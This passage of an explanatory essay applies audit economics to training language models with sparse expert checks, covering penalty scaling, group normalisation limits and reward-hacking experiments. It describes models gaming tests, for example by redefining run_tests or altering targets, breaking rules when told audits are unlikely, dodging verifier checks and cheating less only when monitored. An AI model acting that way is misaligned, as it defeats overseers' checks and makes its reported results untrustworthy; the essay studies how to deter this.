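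Suppose the auditor flags 60% of bad answers and the judge also sees a random 5% of the answers that weren't flagged. The judge then sees 62% of bad answers, and with Ω at 0.6, a gap of about 1 between the solver's rewards is enough to deter them. If the auditor stops flagging anything, the judge sees only 5% of bad answers and the gap has to be 12. Random checks can't replace a good auditor at ordinary penalties, but they do reveal when the auditor has stopped working.

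### Paying human raters

The people who rate outputs or grade essays can also be lazy. They are paid and expect their work to be checked, but reading carefully takes effort. A common proposal is to pay raters when they agree with one another, which requires no expert. Economists call such schemes peer prediction. If the others read carefully, a rater can best predict their verdicts by reading carefully too.

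Raters who are rewarded for agreeing can agree on something other than quality. A student grading an essay can see its length or formatting at a glance, and if everyone grades by length, everyone agrees without reading. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that no scheme that relies only on agreement can rule this out if it has to work without knowing in advance how the raters' impressions are distributed. The reports alone don't show which feature the raters are agreeing about. When reading takes effort and glancing doesn't, there will always be some settings in which every rater prefers the outcome where nobody reads.

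Gao and colleagues then let trusted graders, such as teaching assistants, check some of the work, and compared two ways of paying raters. One pays them for agreeing with the trusted grade when there is a check and with other raters when there isn't. The other pays a fixed amount when there is no check. They found that the second way needs fewer checks, even though the first uses more information.

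For example, suppose a student who reads the essay agrees with the teaching assistant, or with another careful student, 80% of the time, while a student who grades by length agrees with either of them 50% of the time. Agreement earns a student 10, and reading takes effort equivalent to 1 in pay. If pay for unchecked essays is fixed, reading raises a student's expected pay by 3 for each check, so it is worth the effort if *p*, the probability of a check, is at least 1/3, whatever the other students do.

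Students could instead be paid for agreeing with one another on the unchecked essays. If they all grade by length, they always agree, and each earns 10(1 − *p*) + 5*p*. If they all read, each earns 8 minus the effort, or 7. Reading is the better outcome for them only if *p* is at least 60%. Even then, a student whose classmates all grade by length is better off doing the same unless *p* reaches 75%, because the agreement payments reward matching their grades. Gao and colleagues show that every scheme of this kind they knew of needs at least as many checks as fixed pay does. They assume that the pay costs nothing, which suits grades and points better than wages.

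### Checks that depend on the grade

Checks can be even rarer if their frequency depends on the grade. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) covers students grading essays that are either good or bad. Students earn a reward only when a teaching assistant checks the grade they gave and agrees with it. In one example, 80% of essays are good, students and assistants each judge correctly 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort of reading.

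A student who calls every essay good agrees with the assistant 74% of the time, compared with 82% for a careful student. That 8-point difference is worth 2 units of effort per check, so if everyone is checked at the same rate, half of the essays need a check. Zarkoob and colleagues found that the best rule checks 10% of "good" grades and 29% of "bad" ones. At these rates, a careful student earns as much as one who always says "good" or always says "bad". With three students per essay, the assistant grades 18% of essays instead of 50%.

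The rule favours checks on the rarer grade because students earn their reward through checks, whereas in the tax and loan examples liars fear them. The rule also helps when the effort of reading is large relative to the reward. If the reward is only ten times the effort, a single rate fails even with a check on every essay, because 8 points are worth less than the effort of reading. The rule that depends on the grade still works, with checks on about 25% of "good" grades and 72% of "bad" ones.

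It also means that the instructor should sometimes ignore a check the assistant has already made. When the assistant has graded an essay because one student called it bad, the instructor doesn't always compare the "good" grades with the assistant's. Every extra check on a "good" grade raises the income of students who say "good" without reading, and the instructor would then have to check "bad" grades more often to restore the balance. With ten students per essay, the assistant's share rises to 23%, because it is more likely that at least one of them says "bad".

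### Hiding questions with known answers

*Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob, Abdolhosseini and Leyton-Brown, 2021) describes a peer-grading system used in three computer science courses. Teaching assistants grade a random selection of essays and also mark the students' reviews of them. Rewards for agreement between students are off by default because of Gao and colleagues' result. Students can appeal their grades, but appeals mostly discourage harsh grading, because few students appeal a high one.

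The system also uses essays that an expert has already graded, often from earlier years. An instructor can give these to students as practice or mix them in with real submissions. The software scores a student's review by starting at 10 and subtracting the square of each error, so being off by one on two questions gives 8, and being off by two on one question gives 6. New students start in a supervised group, where an assistant also grades everything they grade. By default, they leave the group once their last five reviews total at least 35 points out of 50.

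In a course with 117 students and 1,203 submissions, assistants wrote 460 reviews. About 40% of students had left the supervised group by the first assignment, and the share stayed near 80% from the second assignment on. Zarkoob and colleagues haven't run a formal study, so these figures don't show how accurate the students' grades were or what would have happened without the checks.

Commercial data-labelling companies commonly hide questions with known answers, called gold or test questions, among ordinary tasks. These need little expert time because an expert answers each one only once. If 200 raters each do 200 tasks, including the same 20 hidden questions, 20 expert answers provide 4,000 checks. Getting as many checks by auditing the raters' ordinary work would take 4,000 expert reviews.

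Hidden questions also largely remove the commitment problem. The company has paid the expert before the raters start and a computer marks the answers, so skipping the check would save little. But hidden questions have two drawbacks that random audits don't. They reveal careless raters without correcting any ordinary answers, and raters who learn to recognise them, or who share them, can be careful only on those questions. If 10% of tasks are hidden questions and a rater can spot half of them, the chance that any other task is a check falls to about 5%.

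The same method can test an inspector. Agarwal and colleagues cite David Rahman, who showed in 2012 that a principal can keep a monitor honest by occasionally arranging violations for it to find. For an auditor model, these violations could be programs with known bugs. Unlike a random review of unflagged answers, planted bugs still give the auditor something to catch after the solver improves.

### What firms choose to spend

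A firm can also pay people more so that they have more to lose. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) models a principal who hires companies and writes the chance of an inspection into the contract. A company that skips safety measures loses its pay if an inspector finds out or if an accident happens. If the pay is 100, the safety measures cost 20 and skipping them creates a 5% chance of an accident, the principal has to inspect with a probability of about 16%. If the pay is 200, a probability of about 5% is enough, and at 400 the risk of an accident alone deters the company.

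Fallah and Jordan find that when inspections get more expensive, the principal inspects less and pays the companies more. When it has only a few inspectors, it may give up on many of the companies that are expensive to inspect and concentrate on those that are cheap to inspect. Companies then gain from making themselves harder to inspect, as the towns competing for a hospital do.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which every firm faces this decision. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to raising a measured score without helping the firm, for example by passing a test without solving the problem. The more capacity the agents divert, the greater the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. A firm can pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive to its own agents.

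Verification reduces diversion less when every firm adopts it. As AI agents do more useful work, firms want more staff to work alongside them, and because the number of workers is fixed, wages rise. Higher wages make further useful AI work less profitable, so the agents, which also value their firm's profits, have more reason to divert capacity. The size of this effect depends on the model's parameters. In one version, wages are half of output, useful AI work has 80% as much influence on output as labour does, and agents divert 20% of capacity. If one firm cuts its agents' gain from diversion by a fifth, they divert about 14.3%, compared with about 14.9% if every firm does the same, leaving aside any change in the risk of disaster.

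Pinter finds that because of this effect, more spending on verification doesn't necessarily make people better off if firms keep the same AI capacity. People can be better off if all firms together shift a little spending from capacity to verification, because this lowers the risk of a disaster without reducing useful output. A single firm has less reason to make that shift, since it bears the whole cost but shares the reduction in risk with everyone else.

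## What does an audit do to a model in training?

A language model in training usually has no information about audits or penalties before it produces an output. The formulas of audit theory still apply, but they describe the average score an output receives instead of what a person expects to happen.

### From taxpayer to model

| Item | In the economic models | In training |
| --- | --- | --- |
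| State | A fact that the agent knows and the principal doesn't, such as an income | Whether a passing output really works, which the model may not know either |
| Report | A claim that the agent chooses | An output, which the tests turn into a pass or a fail |
| Audit | A check that the agent has reason to fear or hope for | An expert's verdict, which reaches the model only as a changed score |
| Penalty | Money or a prize, up to what the agent can lose | Any number that the developer writes in place of the 1 |
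| Participation | The agent refuses a contract that leaves it worse off | The model can't refuse |
| Commitment | A promise that the agent has to believe | A rule in the training code, which the model normally never sees |

Like a lender who checks low reports, a developer who checks passes is checking the claim that benefits the agent. Experts who reviewed failing outputs might find good work that the tests had wrongly rejected, which would help repair the tests but wouldn't catch any false passes.

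Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, applied a model of income tax evasion to the training of small chat models. They treat the chat model as a firm and the reward model that scores it as the firm's regulator. Two stronger reward models supply a "gold" score, which stands for true quality. Each output keeps the regulator's score unless it is audited. An audited output gets the gold score instead, minus a fine if the regulator's score exceeded the gold score by more than a set tolerance. Similarly, a tax evader who is caught owes the unpaid tax plus a penalty.

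### The break-even audit rate

Let *a* be the score for a pass, *b* the score for a fail and *c* the score for a false pass that an expert catches. If the developer audits each pass with probability *p*, a false pass scores on average

$$(1-p)\,a + p\,c = a - p\,(a-c)$$

This is lower than the score for a fail when

$$p > \frac{a-b}{a-c}$$

This is Becker's condition, with *a* − *b* as the gain from cheating and *a* − *c* as the fine. In the running example, a pass scores 1, a fail scores 0 and experts review 2% of passes. A false pass scores 1 − 0.02(1 − *c*) on average, which is lower than a fail's 0 only if *c* is below −49.

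In Li and colleagues' LeetCode experiments, a pass earned 3.5, a fail 0.5 and a caught false pass −2.5, so the break-even audit rate was 50%. Their budget covered 33% of passes. If those audits are random, a false pass scores about 1.5 on average, which is still more than a fail. This calculation ignores the group normalisation they used, but it correctly predicts that random audits would fail to stop the hacking.

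The condition compares a false pass with a fail, whereas GRPO compares a false pass with the other outputs in its group. Suppose one of four outputs is a false pass, some of the other three really work, and the developer doesn't normalise. Then the average push on the false pass is negative only if its average score is below the average of the other three.

| Other outputs that really work | Their average score | Penalty needed at *p* = 2% |
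| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 3 | 0 | Below −49 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | Below −32.3 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | Below −15.7 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | Any score below 1 |

A false pass on an easy problem is easy to discourage because good answers already set a high standard. On a hard problem, where every honest attempt fails, discouraging a false pass takes the full penalty. A model also gains the most from a false pass on these hard problems.

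### Scaled penalties as weights

Suppose a developer with unlimited expert time would review every pass and give each false one a score of *c*\*. With random audits, the developer can reach the same average by scaling up the correction and giving each caught false pass

$$c = a + \frac{c^*-a}{p}$$

Its average score is then

$$(1-p)\,a + p\left(a + \frac{c^*-a}{p}\right) = c^*$$

With *a* = 1, *c*\* = 0 and *p* = 2%, *c* is 1 − 50 = −49, which is also the break-even penalty. The two match because Becker's smallest sufficient fine is the gain divided by *p*, and here the gain equals the correction a full review would make.

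Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. A pollster who visits one household in 50 and finds two without heating estimates that 100 households have none, because each visited household stands in for 50. In the same way, each false pass that an expert finds stands in for the 49 that nobody reviewed. If 100 out of 1,000 passes are false, the total correction is the same for any audit rate:

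| Passes reviewed, out of 1,000 | False passes caught, on average | Score for a caught false pass | Total correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2 | −49 | 2 × −50 = −100 |
| 100 | 10 | −9 | 10 × −10 = −100 |
| 500 | 50 | −1 | 50 × −2 = −100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 × −1 = −100 |

Li and colleagues proved that the average update is also the same in all four rows if the developer doesn't normalise. The average then depends on the audit scheme only through the audit probability times the correction, *p*(*c* − *a*), for each false pass, so it is the same whether the developer audits outputs one by one or in whole groups. Group normalisation breaks this equality. Individual updates vary far more when audits are rare.

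A similar result holds for graded scores. Wang and colleagues set the audit probability times the fine to 1. If the regulator overrates an output by ρ, and ρ is more than the tolerance τ, the output's average score works out as

$$\text{gold score} + \tau - p\rho$$

When *p* is small, this is close to the gold score plus a constant, so the regulator's mistake almost disappears from the average. In theory, a 2% audit rate with a fine of 50 should therefore work about as well as a 20% rate with a fine of 5, but frequent audits with small fines did better in their training runs.

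### A threat and a correction

In Becker's theory, a fine can deter people without anyone ever paying it, because each agent thinks about the fine before acting.

An update can act only on outputs that the model has already produced. If 1% of outputs are false passes and experts review 2% of passes, they catch one false pass per 5,000 outputs on average. With 256 outputs per update, as in Li and colleagues' LeetCode experiments, they catch one about every 20 updates. Over a run of 40 updates, the developer can expect them to catch two, but there is a 13% chance that they catch none. In that case, a penalty of −49 for false passes has no effect on the model because no output receives it.

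Training rewards the false passes that nobody reviews. Suppose 50 false passes each appear in a group with three honest failures. Experts catch one of them, and the developer doesn't normalise. Each of the 49 uncaught false passes has an advantage of 0.75. The caught one has a score of −49, its group's average is −12.25, and its advantage is −36.75. Since 49 × 0.75 is 36.75, the 50 advantages sum to zero. But the model receives them as 49 small pushes towards false passes and one large push away from them, in random order and on different problems. Their effects cancel only if the model hardly changes in the meantime and all 50 pushes act on the same habit.

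When audits deter every taxpayer, each one still has the threat in mind. When training has made false passes very rare, the experts find none, and the audits stop affecting the model. This does no harm for a while, because false passes that never occur can't earn rewards either. But the model isn't deterred by the prospect of being caught, as a taxpayer is. If a new kind of task brings false passes back, an average of about 49 will receive the full reward before an expert catches one. There is an even chance that the first 34 all go uncaught.

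The update changes more than one output because all of a model's outputs depend on the same parameters. Making one empty cache less likely may also make others less likely, but audit theory can't predict how far this effect spreads. Moya and colleagues simulated audits that always covered the same set of false passes. Fewer false passes remained at the end when that set included more of them at the start.

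When a model learns from sampled outputs, the developer benefits because commitment to the audits matters less. A model with no information about the audits can't adjust in advance to their ending. If the developer cancels them, the model changes only as unreviewed false passes start to earn rewards, so the damage comes later and more slowly than it would with taxpayers.

### No wealth and no exit

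Limited wealth caps the penalty in many of the economic models, but not in training. A model owns nothing and suffers no economic hardship, so a developer can set a penalty of −4,999 as easily as −49. The developer also doesn't have to compensate the model for risk, as a lender does a risk-averse borrower. Becker's cheapest scheme, with a huge penalty and almost no audits, therefore looks more practical here than in law, although group normalisation caps the penalty again.

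An economic agent can also leave the contract. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) model a contractor who answers questions by running a language model and receives a share of the value of the answers. The contractor pays for every token, or small piece of text, that the model produces, and the first tokens bring no correct answers. Below a certain share, about 5% with their figures for a one-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems, the contractor does better by producing nothing. A principal who added heavy fines would have to raise the share to keep the contractor.

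Neither the model that the contractor runs nor a model in training can leave. The closest either can come is to produce an output that avoids the audit. Suppose the developer doubles the correction, so that a false pass scores −1 on average, which at a 2% audit rate means a penalty of −99. If only 40% of the outputs that pass the tests on a hard problem really work, passing scores 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2 on average, while failing scores 0. Training would then push the model towards failing on purpose or declining to answer, as Agarwal and colleagues' solver did when it earned a small reward for declining. With a penalty of −49, a false pass scores 0 on average, so attempting the problem never scores worse on average than failing.

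### Models that read about the audits

A developer could tell a model about the audits. Models that write out their reasoning can consider a stated rule before they act, so a threat might deter them as it deters people. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested this by putting rules and penalties in a model's instructions.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve language models the job of a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down. Each model had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental rule in its instructions called for a certified supplier, and the cheapest of those charged $5,200, compared with $2,800 for the cheapest uncertified one. Breaking the rule therefore saved $2,400. The instructions either left out enforcement or described it at one of three levels. Becker's condition gives the audit rate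 at which each fine would cancel the saving:

| Stated fine | Stated chance of an audit | Audit rate that cancels the saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2,400 | "Unlikely" | 100% |
| $4,800 | "Possible" | 50% |
| $7,200 | "Likely" | 33% |

When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always obeyed it. Adding the small fine lowered compliance in seven of the twelve. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4 from 100% to 48%. Some of the other drops were only a few points, too small to mean much with 25 trials per condition. At the largest fine, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100%.

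Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine. On this reading, the fine becomes a price for breaking the rule. Becker's theory rules out that effect, because in it adding a fine can never make breaking a rule more attractive. But the instructions with the small fine also said that an audit was unlikely, while the instructions without a fine didn't mention audits. The models may have reacted to learning that enforcement was weak, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

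Some models complied much more often when told that others had been caught. In one version of the task, with the small fine and a rule worded as plain information, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. When its instructions added that a similar company had been fined, it complied 92% of the time. In another test, every model complied 9% of the time or less when an employee mentioned a tight deadline. The effect of a stated threat therefore depends on what else is in the instructions, while a penalty in training enters the update whatever the prompt contains.

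In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a question and then rates how much each part of the question influenced its answer. A verifier can check only a few of these ratings, which it does by changing one part of the question at a time and seeing whether the answer changes. It penalizes the model by the squared difference between the rating and the measured influence.

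If the verifier mostly checks the parts that the model rates as important, the model's best strategy is to rate everything as unimportant. Suppose changing one part changes the answer half of the time, and the verifier tries three changes. An honest rating of 0.5 still loses 0.083 on average when checked, because three tries give only a rough estimate, whereas a rating of zero avoids both the check and the loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that spending part of the budget on checks that ignore the ratings removes this incentive. When they showed five commercial models the payoffs, the models switched almost perfectly between honest ratings and zeros as the audit rule changed. Because the models were shown the payoffs, this result is weaker evidence that a model would work out the best strategy for itself.

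In *Law in Silico* (2025), language models played people who might commit crimes. The simulated crime rate fell as the stated consequences became harsher, and reached zero when the instructions described serious consequences as likely. That wording changes both the chance and the severity of punishment. On coding tasks, *Truthgate* (2026) found that a notice about monitoring cut one model's cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to 8. Models that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave well only when they expect a check.

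None of these experiments varied a numerical audit rate and a numerical fine separately. They can't show whether a model would treat a 1% chance of losing 10,000 like a 50% chance of losing 200, the trade-off Becker's theory is about. Wang and colleagues varied the two numbers separately, but only in the scores, and their models never read about the audits. The experiments with stated rules also tested finished models, so a fine on the purchasing assistant's employer didn't change the assistant's parameters.

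If a developer put the audit rule in the training prompts, the model could respond to the announced threat as well as learn from its scores, but training could then undermine the threat. Suppose the prompt announces a 2% audit rate, and a false pass scores 1 if it isn't audited and −10 if it is. A model that took this seriously might avoid false passes at first. But a false pass would score 1 − 0.02 × 11 = 0.78 on average, compared with 0 for a fail, so whenever the model reasoned that an audit was unlikely and gave a false pass, training would usually reinforce that reasoning. For the threat to last, the penalty would have to be large enough that a false pass scored no more than a fail on average.

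### Paying to see the reward

AI researchers studied how to train systems with limited checking before language models became common. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term scalable oversight for the problem of training a system towards a goal that takes too many resources to evaluate every time it acts. They proposed studying it through semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the learner sees its reward for only a small share of its attempts but has to do well on all of them.

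In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a 2016 workshop), the learner chooses an action at each step and also chooses whether to see the reward. Its total counts every reward, seen or unseen, minus a fixed amount for each time it chose to look. Schulze and Evans (2018) add in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that a learner that does something bad without looking is not "*knowingly* punished".

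A learner loses much more when it is penalized for each reward it observes. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between several options with unknown average rewards. Over *n* rounds, its worst-case loss compared with always choosing the best option grows like *n*<sup>1/2</sup> if it observes rewards without penalty, and like *n*<sup>2/3</sup> if each observation carries a penalty. For a million rounds, these are 1,000 and 10,000, before constant factors. The difference arises when options are nearly equal, because trying the slightly worse one loses almost nothing in reward, but a penalized learner loses the full penalty each time it observes the result.

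Krueger and colleagues point out that the best strategy is to make costly observations for a while and then stop for good. A learner that skips an observation learns nothing new and has less time left to use any later information, so an observation that wasn't worth its cost before can't be worth it afterwards. A learner that judges each observation separately stops too early, because one more observation rarely changes which option seems best. Their rule estimates how many observations it would take to change which option seems best, then compares their total cost with the loss from a wrong choice. In simulations, the rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it worked reliably at both high and low costs.

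They also found that some rewards are never worth observing. Observing a reward is useful only if it could change a choice. Every chess game starts from the same position, so a player gains nothing from learning that position's value.

Schulze and Evans showed that common exploration methods fail completely in this setting. Some of them pick a plausible guess about the world and plan as if it were true. An agent that already knew the world would gain nothing by paying to see a reward, so these methods never pay and never learn. Schulze and Evans built a planner that simulates possible futures, including how it would use the information it bought. It came close to the best possible result on small problems and beat simpler rules on larger ones, though they found obstacles to scaling it up.

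Spot-checked training differs from active reinforcement learning in who pays for information and in how unchecked cases are treated. The developer pays for the audits, while the model's outputs determine what there is to find. In active reinforcement learning, the learner doesn't update on rewards that go unobserved. In spot-checked training, a false pass that nobody reviews still gives the model a reward of 1.

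The advice to review for a while and then stop doesn't apply to a model in training either. It assumes that each option's average reward never changes, so early observations stay valid, but a model's outputs change with every update. If 1% of passes are false when the reviews stop and 30% are false a few hundred updates later, the early reviews won't reveal the increase.

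## Can a larger penalty make up for rarer reviews in training?

In the running example, experts review 2% of passes, and a score of −49 for each false pass they catch brings the average score of a false pass down to 0, the same as a fail. In theory, this has the same effect as reviewing everything. In the closest tests so far, one run with a scaled-up correction needed only a third of the usual reviews, but simpler versions of the idea either let false passes return or left the model worse at its task. Rare, large penalties make training noisy, and group normalisation removes most of their size before they reach the model.

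### How noisy a score of −49 is

A false pass in the running example scores 1 with a probability of 98% and −49 with a probability of 2%. Since the mean is 0, the variance is 0.98 × 1² + 0.02 × 49² = 49, and the standard deviation is 7. If experts reviewed every pass, each false pass would score exactly 0, with no spread at all. At a review rate of *p*, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

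The last column of the next table shows how many false passes the model must produce before their average score is typically within 0.5 of the true value.

| Review rate | Score for a caught false pass | Standard deviation | False passes needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| 10% | −9 | 3 | 36 |
| 2% | −49 | 7 | 196 |
| 0.1% | −999 | 32 | 3,996 |

Each row works out to two to four catches. A larger penalty makes each catch count for more, but the developer still needs several catches to learn anything reliable. If 1% of outputs are false passes and each update uses 256 outputs, it takes about 77 updates to produce 196 false passes, nearly twice the length of Li and colleagues' runs.

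After 100 false passes, there is a 40% chance that the experts have caught one or none. In that case, the average score of a false pass is still above 0, so training has favoured false passes over honest failures up to that point. There is also a 14% chance that the experts have caught four or more, which pushes the model away from false passes at least twice as hard as a full review would.

### Why an unbiased update can still train badly

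Without group normalisation, the update with scaled penalties is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. But the model changes after every batch of outputs, so a later error in the opposite direction may not undo an earlier one.

A scaled penalty also affects the other outputs in the group. Suppose an expert catches the empty cache in its group of four, and the other three attempts are honest failures. The group's average falls to −12.25, so each failure gets an advantage of 12.25. A correct answer grouped with three failures would get 0.75. The update makes three broken programs more likely, and pushes each about sixteen times as hard as it would normally push a working one. In the other 98% of cases, each failure gets an advantage of −0.25, so its expected advantage is zero, but the rare push is still large.

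Training code also clips gradients, which shrinks any update longer than a set limit. Li and colleagues set that limit at 1. In the earlier example of 50 false passes, one correction of 36.75 cancels 49 small pushes of 0.75. If each false pass arrives in its own update, and an update is as long as the false pass's advantage, clipping cuts the correction to 1 and leaves the small pushes unchanged. In real batches, hundreds of other outputs dilute the effect, but clipping still shrinks the largest updates most, and those tend to be the ones that contain a caught false pass.

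The optimiser, which turns each update into a change of parameters, adds a similar distortion. The common optimiser AdamW divides each step by a running measure of the size of recent updates, so it shrinks a rare, huge correction and the ordinary steps that follow it. Li and colleagues point out that their guarantee covers only the raw update, before either adjustment.

### A floor under the advantage

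Group normalisation removes the noise problem by removing the size of the penalty. Li and colleagues prove that, in a group of *K* outputs, no advantage can fall below

$$-\frac{K-1}{\sqrt{K}}$$

however low the score. The floor is −1.5 for 4 outputs, −2.47 for 8 and −3.75 for 16.

For the proof, let $e_i$ be the difference between the score of output *i* and the group's average, and let σ be the group's standard deviation. The differences add up to zero, and their squares add up to $(K-1)\sigma^2$. Since $e_i$ is minus the sum of the other *K* − 1 differences, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (the square of a sum of *n* numbers is at most *n* times the sum of their squares) gives

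$$e_i^2 \le (K-1)\sum_{j \ne i} e_j^2 = (K-1)\left[(K-1)\sigma^2 - e_i^2\right]$$

Collecting the $e_i^2$ terms gives $K e_i^2 \le (K-1)^2\sigma^2$. The advantage is $e_i/\sigma$, so its size is at most $(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$.

An output reaches the limit when all the others in its group have the same score. In the group with the empty cache and three failures, a penalty of −0.01 already gives the empty cache an advantage of −1.5, and a penalty of −49 gives exactly the same. If nobody catches it, its advantage is 1.5. On average, at a review rate of *p*, it gets

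$$(1-p) \times 1.5 - p \times 1.5 = 1.5\,(1-2p)$$

This is negative only if experts review more than half of the passes. If they review 2%, it is 1.44, compared with 1.5 if they review none. A larger group doesn't help, because the reward for an uncaught false pass grows as fast as the largest possible penalty.

The next table gives the review rate at which even an unlimited penalty starts to discourage a false pass in a group of four:

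| Other outputs that really work | Advantage if not caught | Lowest advantage if caught | Review rate needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 3 | 1.50 | −1.50 | 50% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.87 | −1.50 | 37% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.50 | −1.50 | 25% |
| 3 of 3 | 0 | −1.50 | Any |

Limited liability has the same effect on audit rates in economics.

As the penalty on a caught output grows, the advantage of every other output in its group approaches $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.5 in a group of four. Suppose the group has two false passes and two honest failures, and the expert catches one of the false passes. The caught one scores −49 and gets an advantage of −1.50, while the uncaught false pass gets 0.53 and each failure gets 0.49. The update therefore reinforces the uncaught false pass slightly more than the honest failures.

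A very large penalty also shrinks the differences in advantage between the other outputs. If a group has one caught false pass, one correct answer and two failures, a penalty of −1 gives advantages of −1.22, 1.22, 0 and 0. With a penalty of −49, the false pass drops only to −1.50, but the correct answer falls to 0.53 and the failures rise to 0.49. The model then learns almost nothing from that group about which honest attempt was right.

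### Four false passes and four failures

Li and colleagues worked through a group of eight with scores from *Countdown-Code*, their second training environment. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Countdown-Code*. The model has to combine a few given numbers into a target number, as in the television game Countdown, and to write its answer into a short program. It can also cheat, for example by changing the target to a number it can reach. In Li and colleagues' version, a pass scores 1.2 and a well-formed fail 0.2. They reviewed 28% of passes and wanted a false pass to score −0.8 on average, so the scaled penalty was

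$$1.2 + \frac{-0.8 - 1.2}{0.28} = -5.94$$

Four of the eight outputs are false passes and four are failures. The push on false passes is the sum of their normalised advantages, divided by eight. Experts review each pass independently, so the number they catch varies:

| False passes caught | Chance | Push on false passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 27% | +0.468 |
| 1 | 42% | −0.083 |
| 2 | 24% | −0.212 |
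| 3 | 6% | −0.330 |
| 4 | 0.6% | −0.468 |

The average is +0.016, so training very slightly encourages false passes. It is −0.468 if experts review all four and +0.468 if they review none. Without group normalisation, the scaled penalty and the full review would both give −0.25, as the theory of weighting predicts.

The scaled penalty helps somewhat here. Using the same number of reviews to check the whole group 28% of the time, with a penalty of −0.8, gives an average push of +0.206. But the benefit shrinks as the review rate falls. At 2%, there is a 92% chance that experts catch none of the four, and the average push is about +0.42 even with a penalty of nearly −99.

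### Other evidence on normalisation

*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) finds nearly the same limit, $\sqrt{K-1}$ for a group of $K$ outputs, or 3.87 for 16. The slight difference arises because it divides by a different version of the standard deviation. It also shows that one extreme score affects every other output in the group, while the size of that score is lost. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two outputs per group, normalisation keeps only which of them scored higher.

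Normalisation also enlarges small differences in reward. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), AI agents earned a tiny bonus for predictions on top of the reward for finishing a task. When every attempt in a group failed, only the bonus differed between them, and the normalised advantages reached 5 to 9 in size. They could get this large because GRPO was comparing up to 200 steps at once, which allows values up to about 14. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that when scores are noisy and close together, dividing by their spread turns noise into large advantages. Skipping this step improved the results in that case, but made little difference when rewards were rare and noise-free.

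The limit applies to rare successes as well as to penalties. Suppose a model solves a problem one time in ten. A correct answer is then three standard deviations above the model's true success rate. But in a group of four, its advantage can't exceed 1.73, even with the more generous version of the bound. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove that correct answers to very hard problems get too small an advantage in small groups in this way, and that normalisation doesn't fix it.

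The evidence closest to economic theory comes from forecasting. A proper scoring rule pays a forecaster so that reporting an honest probability earns the most on average. Like a fine in audit theory, the rule depends on the exact size of the payments. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained the language model GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events under two such rules, with and without normalisation. With normalisation, the forecasts got steadily worse under both rules, mainly because the model became overconfident, though it still picked the right outcome about as often. Normalisation kept the ranking of the forecasts but distorted the incentive to state honest probabilities.

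A developer can avoid the floor by leaving out normalisation, but then the noise returns.

### Zeroing or reflecting a caught reward

Even under normalisation, it matters whether the penalty puts a caught false pass below an honest fail or only level with it. If the empty cache scores 0 after a review, like the three failures beside it, all four advantages are zero. The review has removed the reward for cheating, but the model learns nothing from the group, while uncaught false passes in other groups still get positive advantages.

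Li and colleagues proposed a reflected penalty, which is as far below the score for a fail as the score for a pass is above it. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the penalty is −1. The empty cache then gets −1.5 instead of 1.5, and each failure gets 0.5 instead of −0.5. The update is the exact opposite of the one the false pass would have caused, with or without normalisation.

They compared the two on the LeetCode puzzles, where a fail scores 0.5 and the reflected penalty is −2.5. Each run started from a model that cheated in about a quarter of its outputs. The results cover the last ten of 40 updates, and a figure for each run appears where there was more than one:

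| Passes reviewed | Score for a caught false pass | False passes at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 53.4% |
| Eight groups per update, chosen at random | 0.5 | 42.5% |
| Eight groups per update, fewest passes first | 0.5 | 46.4% |
| Eight groups per update, fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0.04% |
| All | 0.5 | 21.1%, 1.4%, 8.4% |
| All | −2.5 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

Even with a check on every pass, treating caught false passes as ordinary failures didn't reliably stop the cheating. This is partly because some outputs define their own run_tests function and also solve the puzzle. These outputs are correct, so they keep their full reward, which reinforces defining run_tests. In the three runs with full review and a score of 0.5, between 1.8% and 43% of the final outputs still defined their own tests, compared with at most 0.12% with the reflected penalty.

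These runs show no sign that a reflected penalty teaches the model to fail on purpose, though in principle it could. With eight groups reviewed, the model answered correctly about 5 points more often with a penalty of −2.5 than with a score of 0.5.

In another run, a penalty of −0.25 also stopped the cheating, though it is only 0.75 below the score for a fail, a quarter of the distance of the reflected penalty. The theory predicts this because, when every pass in a group is false and an expert has caught them all, normalisation makes any score below a fail discourage cheating equally.

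### Weighted penalties in real training

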